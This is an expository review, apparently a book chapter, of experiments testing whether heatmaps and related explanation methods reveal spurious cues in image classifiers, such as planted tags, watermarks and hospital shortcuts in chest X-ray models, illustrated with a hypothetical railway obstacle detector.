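An experimenter who trains one classifier with a planted failure and another without it knows how they differ before looking at any heatmap. If the heatmaps from the two look alike, the explanation method has failed to reveal the difference, however sensible each heatmap looks on its own. Researchers have run such experiments with hospital tags, watermarks, coloured squares and blurred backgrounds. Heatmaps looked good in the early results, but much worse once clean models were available for comparison.

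### The planting procedure

Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022), in *Post Hoc Explanations May Be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, describe the procedure in full. For the railway, it would have five steps:

1. Choose a cue and one class to carry it. The engineers paste the caption onto every "obstructed" training image and leave the "clear" ones alone.
2. Train one classifier on the altered images and another on the originals.
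3. Measure whether each classifier depends on the caption, by pasting it onto images that lack it and counting how many outputs change to "obstructed".
4. Compute heatmaps from both classifiers for the same images, with and without the caption.
5. Check whether the heatmaps distinguish the classifier that depends on the caption from the one that doesn't.

The count in step 3 gives what Adebayo and colleagues call the spurious score:

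score = P( *f*(*x* + cue) = *j* | *f*(*x*) ≠ *j* ),

where *j* is the class that carried the cue in training, *f*(*x*) is the class that the model chooses, and *x* + cue is the image after pasting. The condition leaves out images that the model already puts in class *j*, since the cue couldn't move them there. Adebayo and colleagues called a model "spurious" if its score was above 0.85 for one of their cues, and "normal" if its score was below 0.1 for every cue and every class. If the caption turned 180 of 200 clear images into alarms, the score would be 0.90 and the classifier would count as faulty. If it turned 8 of them, the score would be 0.04 and the classifier would count as clean.

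The experiment would exclude a classifier with a spurious score of 0.40, although it would raise 80 false alarms on those 200 images. The experiment therefore tests an easier contrast than the one a railway is likely to face. The spurious score also counts only changed decisions. If the caption always raised the alarm score from 0.05 to 0.45, and the threshold was 0.5, the classifier would have a spurious score of 0 and count as clean.

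### Results for four faults

Adebayo and colleagues had run a simpler set of experiments in 2020, in *Debugging Tests for Model Explanations*. They tested 15 attribution methods on the classifier that had learned to sort birds and dogs by their backgrounds, and used SSIM to compare each heatmap with two answer maps. The first put all the attribution on the background. Thirteen methods scored between 0.44 and 0.70 against it, but two variants of SmoothGrad scored below 0.08. The second weighted the background by the attribution the same method gave it when the picture contained no animal. All 15 methods scored between 0.78 and 0.98 against this map, and the highest score went to VarGrad, one of the two SmoothGrad variants that had scored below 0.08 against the first.

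They concluded that the methods can reveal a planted background. That may be right, but the answer map evidently matters a great deal. Their table also has no figures for a classifier trained on ordinary backgrounds, so nobody can tell how much of the attribution on the sky the planted fault caused.

The methods did less well on the other faults. To test wrong labels, Adebayo and colleagues flipped 10% of the training labels. They then compared heatmaps of the same training picture from two models, one trained with the right label for that picture and one with the wrong label. The similarity was between 0.73 and 0.99 for every method. If the railway's archive contained pictures of wet leaves labelled as debris, their heatmaps would probably look normal.

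The experiment on damaged weights used the cascading randomisation test on a trained VGG-16 network. In line with the proof by Sixt and colleagues, the maps from Guided Backpropagation, Deconvolution (an older, related method) and several LRP-type methods hardly changed while only the upper layers were random. If a software update left the last layers of a track monitor at random values, these maps would still look normal.

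The fourth fault was an input of a kind the network had not been trained on. Adebayo and colleagues gave small pictures of clothing to networks trained on other images, such as handwritten digits or ordinary photographs, and compared the maps with those from a network trained on clothing. Gradient maps had a visual similarity of 0.57 to 0.70, but the rank correlation between their pixels was about zero. A person would see the outline of the same shirt in both maps, even though the order of its pixels by importance in one map was unrelated to the order in the other.

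### Tags, stripes and blur

In 2022, Adebayo and colleagues ran experiments that included the missing clean models. They used hand X-rays sorted into five age groups, knee X-rays graded for arthritis, and photographs of ten dog breeds. Their three cues were a hospital tag, a pattern of vertical stripes, and a blurred background. For each condition, they trained five models from different starting weights.

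The experiments used SSIM to compare heatmaps in four ways. The measure for known cues compares a faulty model's map of a tagged image with an answer map that marks only the tag, so a high value is good. The false-alarm measure has two versions, and high values are bad in both. One compares a clean model's map of a tagged image with the same answer map, and the other compares it with the faulty model's map. The measure for unknown cues compares the faulty and clean models' maps of untagged images. A high value there means an engineer who has only ordinary images would see nothing unusual. The table gives the averages for the tag.

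| Images | Method | Faulty model against tag-only answer | Clean model against tag-only answer | Faulty against clean, tagged images | Faulty against clean, untagged images |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Bone age | Gradient | 0.65 | 0.56 | 0.51 | 0.37 |
| Bone age | SmoothGrad | 0.66 | 0.53 | 0.55 | 0.39 |
| Bone age | Integrated Gradients | 0.67 | 0.46 | 0.53 | 0.35 |
| Bone age | Guided Backpropagation | 0.81 | 0.61 | 0.68 | 0.75 |
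| Knee | Gradient | 0.51 | 0.42 | 0.46 | 0.32 |
| Knee | SmoothGrad | 0.49 | 0.48 | 0.47 | 0.33 |
| Knee | Integrated Gradients | 0.47 | 0.41 | 0.45 | 0.35 |
| Knee | Guided Backpropagation | 0.76 | 0.63 | 0.69 | 0.66 |
| Dogs | Gradient | 0.71 | 0.76 | 0.59 | 0.42 |
| Dogs | SmoothGrad | 0.76 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.41 |
| Dogs | Integrated Gradients | 0.79 | 0.77 | 0.68 | 0.39 |
| Dogs | Guided Backpropagation | 0.88 | 0.81 | 0.73 | 0.64 |

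In the dog rows, the faulty models' maps match the tag-only answer at 0.71 to 0.88, and the clean models' maps match it at 0.73 to 0.81, even though the clean models ignore the tag. With the plain gradient, the clean models' maps match it better than the faulty models' maps do. An engineer who saw only the faulty-model column would conclude that the models had learned the tag, but any cut-off that flagged most of the faulty dog models would flag most of the clean ones too.

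Comparing faulty models with clean ones is more promising in the bone-age rows, where the faulty models are ahead by 0.09 to 0.21. On the knee images, they are ahead by only 0.01 to 0.13.

In the last column, the gradient, SmoothGrad and Integrated Gradients maps of faulty and clean models had a similarity of only 0.32 to 0.42 on untagged images, which Adebayo and colleagues would call weak. So the maps did change when a model learned the tag, but an engineer who has only the faulty model can't see the change without a clean model's map to compare. An engineer who did have a clean model would have little reason to keep using the faulty one. Training again from other starting weights can also change a map, and the table doesn't compare clean models with one another. If two clean models also had a similarity of 0.37, the change would not be evidence that a model had learned the tag.

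SSIM can also give a poor heatmap a high score. A tag-only answer map is blank almost everywhere, so a heatmap can match most of it by being faint in the same places. In *Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)*, Cardozo, Islas Montero and colleagues (2022) tested the measure for known cues on invented heatmaps. An ideal map scored 1.000, but pure noise scored 0.965. Adebayo and colleagues had checked their own measure on pairs of random images and got values below 0.001, so the result may depend on how the software scales the maps. Either way, the comparison between faulty and clean models in the table is more informative than any single value.

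The stripes gave results similar to the tag's, but the blur was much harder to find. Against an answer map that marked the blurred area, the faulty models' maps scored only 0.13 to 0.35. A table in the paper's appendix gives 0.49 to 0.92 for what appears to be the same comparison on bone-age images, so the exact values are doubtful. Poor results for blur would still make sense, because blurring removes the sharp edges that many heatmaps pick up. If most of the railway's pictures of obstructions came from a camera with a slightly unfocused lens, a classifier could learn to associate blur with obstructions, and a heatmap would have no object to mark as the cue.

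### Concepts and training images

Adebayo and colleagues also tested TCAV, which measures how much a class depends on a concept the user supplies. TCAV detected the dependence when they supplied pictures of the tag or the stripes as the concept, and it raised no false alarms on clean models. It missed the blur even when they supplied blur as the concept. When they supplied only anatomical concepts, such as the wrist and the finger joints, a statistical test found no difference between the concept scores of faulty and clean models. That doesn't prove there was no difference, but an engineer looking at those scores would have had no reason to suspect a tag.

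Methods that discover concepts automatically might avoid this problem. Adebayo and colleagues examined one that divides images into segments and treats the segments as candidate concepts. Its segmentation isolated the tag in only 25% of the examples and did not work for stripes or blur.

The researchers also ranked training images by their influence on a prediction. When a faulty model classified a tagged test image, the most influential training images were often tagged too, which would help an engineer who thought to choose a tagged test image. But the same effect makes a common quality measure misleading. This measure is the share of influential training images that belong to the test image's own class. All the tagged training images belonged to one class, so the share was higher when the model was faulty. Someone using it to compare models could therefore prefer the one that had learned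 the tag.

The practical advice is to use heatmaps to confirm a suspicion about a visible cue. The engineer should choose images that contain the cue and generate heatmaps for the class that the cue appeared with in training. The dog rows suggest including a clean model for comparison even then.

### The watermark experiment

The clean models in the 2022 experiments were trained on images without the tag. A clean classifier in service may well have been trained on many images with the cue, spread equally across all classes. Clark and colleagues included that case in 2026, using the three training sets of cats and dogs described earlier: a confounded one (watermarks mostly on dogs), a balanced one and one without watermarks. They used 9,600 pictures and trained 25 convolutional networks on each kind of set, one for each combination of five data splits and five sets of starting weights. They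 then tested every network on all three kinds of images. The table gives the AUROC.

| Training images | Tested on confounded images | Tested on balanced images | Tested without watermarks |
|---|---|---|---|
| Confounded | 0.92 | 0.79 | 0.86 |
| Balanced | 0.89 | 0.89 | 0.89 |
| No watermarks | 0.85 | 0.87 | 0.90 |

Only the networks trained on confounded data benefited from the link between the watermark and dogs, and their performance fell the most when the link disappeared. This is independent evidence of a fault that a heatmap should reveal.

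Clark and colleagues scored the heatmaps by dividing the average attribution of the watermark's pixels by the average over the whole image. A ratio of 1 means the area's attribution is no higher than the image's average. On images without a watermark, the same area had ratios of 1.0 to 1.2 for every method and every kind of training. With the watermark present, the ratios rose to the following values, averaged here over cats and dogs.

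| Method | Confounded training | Balanced training | No watermarks in training |
|---|---|---|---|
| Deconvolution | 1.4 | 1.3 | 1.8 |
| Integrated Gradients | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.4 |
| Gradient SHAP | 1.8 | 1.7 | 2.3 |
| LRP, ε rule | 1.9 | 1.7 | 2.2 |
| LRP, αβ rule | 2.0 | 1.7 | 3.0 |
| Edge filter, no network involved | 1.7 | 1.7 | 1.7 |

Gradient SHAP estimates Shapley values from gradients. The αβ rule treats positive and negative contributions separately. Clark and colleagues used the same settings for this rule as a well-known earlier study in which LRP highlighted a photographer's watermark on pictures of horses.

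The edge filter does not use a network, yet its ratio is close to those that most of the methods gave after confounded training. Whether the test image contained the watermark explained 45% to 67% of the variation in the ratio, depending on the method, while whether training was confounded or balanced explained 2% to 3%. Placing the watermark at random positions gave similar results.

They then repeated the experiment with the colour encoding reversed, so that 1 stood for the darkest value and 0 for the brightest. The pictures looked the same and the networks were just as accurate. But with Gradient SHAP and the ε rule, the watermark now received less attribution than the same area without it. The same happened with Integrated Gradients for the confounded and balanced networks. With Deconvolution and the αβ rule, the watermark still received more attribution than the same area without it.

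To see how this can happen, suppose a network's score rises by *w* when one pixel goes from black to white, and that pixel, part of a bright caption, has a brightness of 0.9. In the usual encoding, Integrated Gradients with a baseline of 0 gives the pixel an attribution of 0.9*w*. In the inverted encoding, the pixel is stored as 0.1, the slope becomes −*w*, and the attribution is −0.1*w*. The attribution is a ninth of its former size, although the picture and the output haven't changed. This is because 0 now means white, so the software compares the photograph with a white picture instead of a black one.

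The inverted-colour test therefore doesn't prove that these maps ignore the network. Inverting the colours changes what the maps measure, as the formula for Integrated Gradients implies it should. But most users leave the baseline at its default, and few would expect the colour encoding to determine whether a caption stands out.

### Objections to the watermark experiment

Clark and colleagues took the absolute value of every attribution before making any comparisons, which discarded information that might have distinguished the networks. In a confounded network, the watermark should consistently count towards "dog", while in a balanced network it might count towards "dog" in some pictures and "cat" in others. Signed maps could show this difference even if the total amount of attribution was the same. The experiment did not test this, so its result applies to heatmaps that show how important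 a region is but not which class it supports.

Another objection is that the confounded networks relied on the watermark only moderately. They still had an AUROC of 0.86 on images without watermarks, so they had learned a good deal about telling cats from dogs. Clark and colleagues did not measure spurious scores, and some of these networks might have scored below the 0.85 that Adebayo and colleagues required. A network that relied almost entirely on the watermark might produce a clearer map.

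A companion experiment by Clark and colleagues partly answers this. They took 30,000 photographs of animals and vehicles, darkened half of the animal pictures and brightened half of the vehicle pictures. Networks trained on these images had an AUROC of 0.97 on images of the same kind but only 0.64 when brightness was no longer linked to the class, so they relied heavily on brightness. Even so, with four of the five methods, the lightness channel's attribution depended mostly on the brightness of the test image, regardless of how the network had been trained. The fifth method, deconvolution, gave altered images more lightness attribution only when training had linked brightness to the class, which is what an engineer would want. However, the lightness channel also carries the outlines of the animals and vehicles, so high attribution there would be hard to interpret for any of the networks.

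The most serious objection is that the control networks may also respond to the watermark. A balanced network may use it as a suppressor variable. For the networks that never saw a watermark in training, AUROC fell from 0.90 to 0.87 on balanced images, half of which had one, so the unfamiliar lettering must have altered some of their scores. A map that marks the watermark for a control network may therefore be faithful, but the engineer can't conclude from it that the network has learned a shortcut.

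The experiment is strong evidence that a highlighted watermark doesn't identify a confounded network, but weaker evidence that heatmaps show nothing about the model. Clark and colleagues did not measure how much the watermark changed each network's score in each picture, so they could not check whether the attribution followed that change. They also tested only one small convolutional architecture, with the software's default settings.

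The 2% to 3% figure slightly understates the signal because it includes images without a watermark, on which the networks could hardly differ. On watermarked cat pictures, Integrated Gradients gave average ratios of 1.89 after confounded training and 1.72 after balanced training. The standard errors imply that the ratios for individual pictures have a standard deviation of about 0.24. If the ratios are roughly normally distributed, someone guessing the type of training from one picture's ratio, using the best cut-off, would be right about 64% of the time. These ratios are averages over five networks, so a guess about a single network would probably be less reliable.

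Averaging over several hundred pictures might make the difference clearer, although the result would still depend on which sound networks served as controls.

### Confounded chest X-rays

The most favourable results for a post-hoc method come from medical images. In *Right for the Wrong Reason*, Sun, Koch and Baumgartner (2023) trained networks to recognise an enlarged heart on chest X-rays. They added an artefact (a hospital tag, bright vertical lines, or a slanted dark area at the lower edge) to 0, 20, 50, 80 or 100% of the positive training images. The test images contained the artefact in the same proportion, so accuracy rose as the fault got worse and was almost perfect at 100%.

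Sun and colleagues measured what proportion of the artefact's pixels were among the 10% of pixels with the highest attribution. If a tag covered 1,000 pixels and 700 of them were in that top tenth, the score would be 0.7. A random heatmap would score about 0.1. They also compared the heatmaps for each image with and without the artefact, since a good method should produce different heatmaps when the artefact changes the classifier's output.

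SHAP, which here estimated Shapley values for regions of the image, was the best post-hoc method. It did extremely well on tags but poorly on the bright lines. Sun and colleagues suggest this is because a small tag fits inside one of SHAP's regions. The caption on camera 7 is also small, so it might be equally easy. Guided Backpropagation marked the artefacts about equally whether or not the training images had contained them. Attri-Net, a network that first draws a map for each disease and then computes its diagnosis from that map, had the best balance. Because its explanation is part of the model, Attri-Net can't explain a classifier that the railway has already trained.

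These results are more positive than those of Adebayo and colleagues, perhaps partly because of the choice of test images. Sun and colleagues kept only images in which adding the artefact reversed the diagnosis, and a method that measures dependence on the artefact is most likely to succeed on those images. An engineer could select images the same way, by pasting a suspected caption onto them and keeping those whose diagnosis changes, but this test would already show that the classifier depends on the caption.

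The selection also makes the controls hard to judge. Sun and colleagues expected a perfect method to score 0 on networks trained without the artefact. If they applied the same filter to those networks, as their description implies, they kept only test images in which the artefact reversed the output. A faithful map should mark the artefact in those images, so some of Guided Backpropagation's apparent false alarms could be correct.

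### Failures caused by a missing cue

All the experiments so far tested mainly for a cue visible in the test image. But at the other nineteen cameras, the railway's classifier misses rocks because the caption isn't there.

Bacha and George planted this kind of failure by putting a red square in the lower right corner of the training images of sheep, but not those of cows. When they tested the network on pictures without squares, it often classified sheep as cows. For one of these errors, Grad-CAM highlighted the sheep. An inspector would probably have concluded that the network had looked at the animal and confused the species, and might have ordered more pictures of sheep.

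The paper's own method draws its maps on training images. The training images that most influenced this error showed sheep with the red square, and the maps marked the square. At the railway, the method could similarly trace a missed rock at camera 12 to old pictures from camera 7 and highlight the caption in them.

Bacha and George tested whether such maps mark the pixels that matter. They erased all but the highest-ranked pixels of a training image, trained the network for one step on what remained, and measured how much the error on a paired test image fell. They compared this with keeping the same number of random pixels, over 1,000 pairs of images. The highest-ranked pixels reduced the error more when they made up 10% to 60% of the image. At 70%, the difference was no longer statistically clear.

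Another experiment varied the strength of a planted cue, using pictures of dogs, ships and cars. The share of dog training images with a coloured patch ranged from 0% to 100%. As the share rose, the networks more often misclassified ships with a patch as dogs, and more of the strongest attribution on the training images fell on the patch.

However, those ships had the patch, so this larger experiment tested a cue that was present. The evidence for a missing cue is the sheep example. The rise in attribution is also partly automatic, because a map can't mark a patch on a training image that doesn't have one. A useful control would put the patch on equal shares of dogs, ships and cars. If the maps still marked it, the method would have the same problem as the heatmaps in the watermark experiment.

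Ordinary heatmaps sometimes point to a cue that is absent from the image. *Introduction to Computer Vision* (Birchfield, 2026), a set of lecture notes produced with the help of AI, describes a small network that separated cats from cars. Every car in its training set had a white 5 × 5 pixel marker in the upper left corner. The network classified 98% of marked test images correctly, but only 63% of unmarked ones. On unmarked images, the Grad-CAM map peaked inside the empty corner 92% of the time, compared with 56% for the plain gradient.

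That is the opposite of the sheep result, and each experiment used only one network, which is too few to explain the difference. Birchfield also reports no figures for a clean network on unmarked images. They would be useful because, in the wafer audit by Jia and colleagues, one network's Grad-CAM maps had a blob in the upper left corner for nearly every class. Still, a heatmap that repeatedly marks an empty corner is worth investigating. An engineer who saw one at camera 12 could check the training images for something that often appears in that corner.

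### Information that people cannot see

A heatmap might contain evidence of a fault in a form that no inspector would notice. Cardozo and colleagues tested this by replacing the inspector with a second classifier. For each of three planted cues (a small square, a stripe, and noise over the whole image), they trained 100 models that depended on the cue and 100 that didn't, all on simple computer-generated pictures of shapes. They trained the second classifier on explanations from 70 models of each kind and tested it on explanations from the remaining 30 of each kind. Its accuracy measures how much the explanations reveal, with 0.5 being no better than guessing.

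The measure was first calibrated with invented heatmaps for the stripe. Ideal heatmaps gave an accuracy of 0.82, noisier ones 0.70 and pure noise 0.51. Even the ideal heatmaps gave only 0.49 on pictures that had no stripe and belonged to a class whose images had never carried one, because a faulty model and a clean one should have the same explanation for those pictures. Better heatmaps therefore could not help an engineer who looked only at such pictures.

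Cardozo and colleagues then tested real methods, including Integrated Gradients, and found that the explanations often contained substantial information about whether a model depended on the cue, but that people often couldn't see it. This fits the watermark experiment, where confounded training raised the attribution consistently, but by too little for anyone to notice in a single map.

Unlike an inspector, the second classifier had been trained on explanations from 70 models with exactly the fault it had to detect. A railway could build such a detector for captions, but it would have to train dozens of classifiers to learn what it could find out directly by pasting in 200 captions. That work would be easier to justify if a detector trained on captions could also recognise dependence on other cues, including ones nobody had thought of. Cardozo and colleagues trained a separate detector for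 each cue, so their results don't show whether that is possible.

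## Case reports of real classifiers that relied on the wrong cue

Some of the best-known faults in image classifiers arose unintentionally. Researchers found classifiers that responded to a photographer's mark, to the hospital that took an X-ray, or to the circumstances in which a patient was scanned. Heatmaps provided the first clue in some of these cases and played no part in others.

### The photographer's mark on the horse pictures

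*Unmasking Clever Hans Predictors and Assessing What Machines Really Learn* (Lapuschkin, Wäldchen and colleagues, 2019) examined two classifiers trained on PASCAL VOC 2007, a public collection of 9,963 photographs long used to compare classifiers. One was a neural network, and the other used Fisher vectors, an older technique. Both recognised horses well. LRP heatmaps for the network marked the horse and rider, but those for the Fisher vector classifier marked the lower left corner, where a small line of text named the picture's source. About a fifth of the horse pictures had this tag, which had gone unnoticed for almost a decade.

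The heatmap suggested that the Fisher vector classifier relied on the tag, and the researchers tested this by editing pictures. When they cut the tag out of horse pictures, the classifier's score for "horse" dropped sharply, while the network's hardly changed. When they pasted the tag onto a picture of a Ferrari, the classifier's answer changed from "car" to "horse". These edits establish that the classifier depended on the tag, whether or not LRP is reliable. The heatmap alone would not establish this, because in the watermark experiment by Clark and colleagues, LRP also marked the watermark for networks trained on images without watermarks.

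The neural network was a partial control, since it didn't depend on the tag and its heatmap didn't mark the tag. But it was a different kind of classifier from the Fisher vector classifier and needed different LRP rules. A Fisher vector classifier trained on pictures without tags would have been a better control.

Lapuschkin and colleagues expected the faulty classifier to fail on horses in the real world. That prediction seems too strong. Four fifths of the horse pictures had no tag, so the classifier must have used something else to recognise those.

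### Finding strategies by clustering heatmaps

Nobody can look through thousands of heatmaps carefully. Lapuschkin and colleagues therefore developed spectral relevance analysis, or SpRAy, which sorts heatmaps into groups so that a person has to inspect only a few from each. It has four main steps:

1. Compute a heatmap for every image of interest, such as all the horse pictures.
2. Shrink the heatmaps to the same small size.
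3. Measure how similar each pair of heatmaps is, and group them by spectral clustering.
4. Use the eigenvalues from the clustering to judge how many distinct groups there are.

Delzer and Bender (2026), in *Reproducibility study on how to find Spurious Correlations, Shortcut Learning, Clever Hans*, describe one common way to do the third step. The similarity of heatmaps *h<sub>i</sub>* and *h<sub>j</sub>* is

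*s<sub>ij</sub>* = exp(−‖*h<sub>i</sub>* − *h<sub>j</sub>*‖² / 2σ²),

where σ sets how quickly similarity falls with distance. The software puts these values in a matrix *S* and computes *L* = *I* − *D*<sup>−1</sup>*S*, where *D* is a diagonal matrix containing the row sums of *S*. The number of eigenvalues of *L* close to zero indicates the number of well-separated groups.

Suppose the railway has four heatmaps, two marking a rock and two marking the caption. If the similarity is 1 within each pair and 0.1 between the pairs, the eigenvalues are 0, 0.18, 1 and 1. The large gap after the second eigenvalue indicates two groups. An engineer still has to look at the heatmaps to find out that one group marks the caption.

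On the horse pictures, SpRAy found four groups. One marked horses and riders, one marked hurdles and other riding equipment, and two marked the tag, one in upright pictures and the other in wide pictures. The tag probably formed two groups because its position differs between the two formats.

SpRAy also exposed a fault in the neural network that had passed the horse test. The network accepted only square images, so the software padded the others. In pictures of aeroplanes, the padding was mostly plain blue, and one group of heatmaps highlighted it. The researchers had already inspected heatmaps for all 20 classes by hand without noticing this. Changing the padding method strongly affected the network's output, which confirmed that the network used the padding.

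### SpRAy with complex cues and very small groups

Delzer and Bender tested SpRAy on harder cases. They checked whether it could sort the images in five collections by a known cue that usually went with the label. Four of the collections had 1,000 images each and came in two versions. In the symmetric version, 98% of each class had the cue value associated with that class, leaving ten exceptions per class. In the asymmetric version, one class was split evenly between the cue values and the other had ten exceptions. In the fifth collection, of ovarian follicles, the label was naturally linked to follicle size.

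The table shows SpRAy's accuracy for the group on which it did worst.

| Task | Cue | Symmetric version | Asymmetric version |
|---|---|---|---|
| Brightness of a small square | Brightness of the background | 82% | 98% |
| Smiling or not | Boldness of a watermark | 20% | No usable groups |
| Blond or not | Sex of the person | No usable groups | No usable groups |
| Cancer in tissue samples | Colour cast from the hospital | 73%, one class only | 65% |
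| Maturity of ovarian follicles | Size of the follicle | 63% (original data) | – |

The 20% result is surprising because a watermark resembles the tag in the horse case. SpRAy put 30 unsmiling faces in the group with a bold watermark, but only 6 of them had a bold one, and it missed 4 of the 10 unsmiling faces that did. The fault was strong enough to find, since the classifier relied almost entirely on the watermark and its accuracy averaged 51% across the four combinations of class and cue. However, every picture had a watermark and only its boldness varied, which makes the task harder than finding a tag that is either present or absent.

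Standard clustering algorithms almost never produced usable groups. Delzer and Bender got most of their results by plotting the heatmaps as points in two dimensions and drawing the boundaries by hand, after trying many settings. They knew which cue they were looking for, and they doubt that someone who didn't could get the same results.

SpRAy sometimes grouped the images by other features. In the tissue samples, it picked out a black bar that covered part of a few images, all from one class. In the portraits, it often grouped people by background colour instead of sex. Delzer and Bender count these results as failures because SpRAy didn't recover the intended cue. The same groupings could be useful to an engineer looking for unknown faults, but the engineer would have to edit the bar or the background to check whether the classifier used it.

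Heatmaps of the portraits that made sense to a person often led to poor clustering, while poor-looking heatmaps of the squares often worked well. The clustering depends on heatmaps being consistent within a group and different between groups, whether or not they are easy to read.

The caption at camera 7 would be fairly easy to find with SpRAy. It is always in the same place, and 20% of the obstructed pictures lack it, so the groups with and without the caption would both be large. A shortcut based on autumn light would probably be much harder to find.

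### Wrong cues in everyday photographs

Wrong cues are also common in standard classifiers of everyday objects. In *Salient Imagenet*, Singla and Feizi (2021) searched for them in 232 classes of the ImageNet photo collection. They started with a network trained to resist small deliberate changes to its input, because the units in its last hidden layer often respond to features that people can recognise. For each class, they chose the five units that contributed most to that class's score.

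Crowd workers then saw the five pictures that activated each unit most, along with heatmaps and versions of the pictures altered to activate the unit even more. The altered versions helped when a heatmap was ambiguous. In one example, the heatmap covered both a cougar and the wires in front of it, but the altered picture showed that the unit responded to the wires. Five workers judged whether each unit's feature belonged to the object. They classed 160 of the 1,160 units as spurious, and 93 of the 232 classes had at least one spurious unit.

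These judgements show only that the features looked wrong to people, so Singla and Feizi added noise to the marked regions and measured how much accuracy fell. They did this in ordinary networks, which had not been used to make the heatmaps. For the class "drake" (a male duck), noise in any of the spurious regions reduced a standard ResNet-50's accuracy by more than 40%, while noise in regions belonging to the bird reduced it by less than 5%. Across all classes, the networks they tested were about as sensitive to noise in spurious regions as in regions belonging to the object.

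Noise has the same weakness as the fills in deletion tests. Comparing the two kinds of region reduces this problem, although differences in their size could still affect the comparison. Singla and Feizi also warn that their method may miss cues with no particular location in the picture.

### Pneumonia across hospitals

In medicine, a drop in performance at a new hospital has often been the first sign that a classifier relied on the wrong cue. *Variable generalization performance of a deep learning model to detect pneumonia* (Zech, Badgeley and colleagues, 2018) describes a network trained on chest X-rays from Mount Sinai Hospital in New York and the US National Institutes of Health (NIH). Its AUROC was 0.931 on new X-rays from those two sources combined, but 0.815 on X-rays from a third source in Indiana.

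The label "pneumonia" applied to 34.2% of the Mount Sinai X-rays but 1.2% of those from NIH. AUROC is the chance that a randomly chosen sick patient gets a higher score than a randomly chosen healthy one. In nearly three quarters of such pairs, the sick patient came from Mount Sinai and the healthy one from NIH, so recognising the hospital was enough to rank them correctly. A rule that ignored the X-ray and used only the hospital's pneumonia rate had an AUROC of 0.861. Within a single hospital, where recognising the hospital doesn't help, the network's AUROC was 0.805 at Mount Sinai and 0.733 at NIH.

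The AUROC therefore fell to 0.815 mostly because the original 0.931 was inflated. In Indiana, the network trained on both sources did better than the networks trained on only one (AUROCs of 0.725 and 0.756), although the differences are uncertain because only 39 of the Indiana X-rays showed pneumonia.

To test the cause, Zech and colleagues created training sets with the same number of patients from each hospital and the same overall pneumonia rate, varying only the rate at each hospital.

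| Pneumonia rate at Mount Sinai | Pneumonia rate at NIH | AUROC, both hospitals | AUROC, Indiana |
|---|---|---|---|
| 9.9% | 0.1% | 0.899 | 0.641 |
| 9% | 1% | 0.860 | 0.650 |
| 5% | 5% | 0.739 | 0.732 |
| 1% | 9% | 0.807 | 0.703 |
| 0.1% | 9.9% | 0.849 | 0.683 |

The balanced network is a good negative control because it performed equally well inside and outside the two hospitals, while the others performed better on familiar hospitals and worse in Indiana. This is strong evidence, independent of any heatmap, that the other networks learned to use the hospital as a shortcut.

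The researchers trained another network to recognise which hospital an X-ray came from, and it was correct for more than 99.9% of the NIH and Mount Sinai X-rays. Its heatmaps strongly marked the corners of the images, including a metal token that technicians place beside the patient to indicate left or right. This shows how a network could recognise the hospital, but not that the pneumonia network used the token.

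The token wasn't needed to identify NIH. The heatmaps divided each X-ray into 49 regions, and on average 36 of them were each enough to identify it with at least 95% certainty. A pneumonia network's heatmap could therefore highlight the lungs, in agreement with a radiologist, even if the network was responding to the way the hospital processed its images.

Images can also differ within one hospital. A network identified whether portable X-rays from Mount Sinai came from the emergency department or the wards without a single error. The emergency department and the wards used scanners from different manufacturers, and the emergency department's images were stored with inverted colours. The researchers noticed this only when they looked through the images.

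### Hip fractures and the circumstances of the scan

Badgeley, Zech and colleagues (2019), in *Deep learning predicts hip fracture using confounding patient and healthcare variables*, found a similar problem without heatmaps. Their classifier detected fractures on hip X-rays from Mount Sinai with an AUROC of 0.78. They suspected that it was using information about the patient and the scan, so they tested it again after matching each X-ray that showed a fracture with the fracture-free X-ray whose recorded variables were most similar.

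| Variables used for matching | AUROC |
|---|---|
| None (random selection) | 0.77 |
| Age and sex | 0.76 |
| Age, sex, body mass index, pain and recent falls | 0.67 |
| All of these, plus scanner, department and other hospital variables | 0.52 |

With full matching, the classifier did no better than chance. Matching only on age and sex, a common precaution, would not have revealed the problem.

The final step matched many hospital variables at once, so it doesn't show how much the scanner contributed, though the case is often described as one about scanners. Networks could identify the scanner model almost perfectly. This classifier was unusually likely to pick it up because it used only ten summary numbers per image, taken from a network trained on everyday photographs, and the scanner model was the best predictor of eight of them. A network trained fully on hip X-rays might have learned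 more about fractures.

Badgeley and colleagues applied the same test to a hip fracture detector that Gale and colleagues had developed in Australia. Its AUROC was 0.99 with and without matching. They had fewer recorded variables to match on, so some dependence could have remained, but an AUROC that high makes much of it unlikely. The detector first cropped the image to the hip joint, which removed the edges where many markings appear, and then processed the joint at much higher resolution.

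A railway could use matching even if its engineer didn't suspect a particular cue. The engineer would pair each picture of an obstruction with one of clear track from the same camera, taken at a similar time of day and in similar weather. If the classifier's AUROC fell sharply on these pairs, something about the circumstances of the picture must have been helping it. The test wouldn't identify the caption as the cue, but it would give the engineer a reason to investigate.

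### Cues that can survive a test at another site

Testing at another site doesn't always expose a shortcut. In 2021, DeGrave and colleagues at the University of Washington studied networks that diagnosed COVID-19 from chest X-rays. HealthExec's *Mute AI not to be trusted to help make imaging-based diagnoses* reports that the team trained the networks on image collections like those in published studies. The networks did far better in tests representing a single hospital than in tests across institutions, but there was evidence that they used shortcuts in both.

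The problem was worst when the training data combined separate collections. If most of the COVID-19 images come from one collection and most of the other images from another, any feature that identifies the collection also predicts the diagnosis. DeGrave and colleagues warned that testing on outside images may not be enough, because the same shortcut can work on them too, and concluded that researchers also need explanations of the classifier's predictions.

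Doctors often treat a collapsed lung with a chest drain, a tube that is easy to see on an X-ray. Zech and colleagues note that many of the NIH X-rays labelled as showing a collapsed lung also show a drain, and warn that a network may learn to recognise the drain instead. Since hospitals everywhere use drains, such a network could still score well at a new hospital. But it would miss patients arriving at the emergency department, who haven't been treated yet and need the diagnosis most.

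Zech and colleagues warned of this but did not measure it. Measuring it would require comparing detection rates for collapsed lungs with and without a drain. Heatmaps of the missed cases might not help, because those images would contain no drain to highlight.

The railway could make the same mistake if staff took most of its pictures of fallen rocks after a repair crew had arrived. The classifier could learn to recognise the crew's orange jackets instead of the rocks, and it would still pass a test at any other railway that collected its pictures the same way.

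### Adding disease to an X-ray

Adding an enlarged heart to an X-ray is harder than pasting a caption onto a picture. *RoentMod* (Cooke, Jung and colleagues, 2026) makes such changes with a generative model, which takes a real chest X-ray and a written instruction, such as to add fluid around the lungs, and produces an edited X-ray that should look like the same patient's.

Two radiologists checked 800 edited images and judged about 93% of them realistic. For six of the eight conditions, RoentMod added the requested condition in 89–99% of cases. It was less reliable for lung nodules and emphysema, so the researchers dropped those two.

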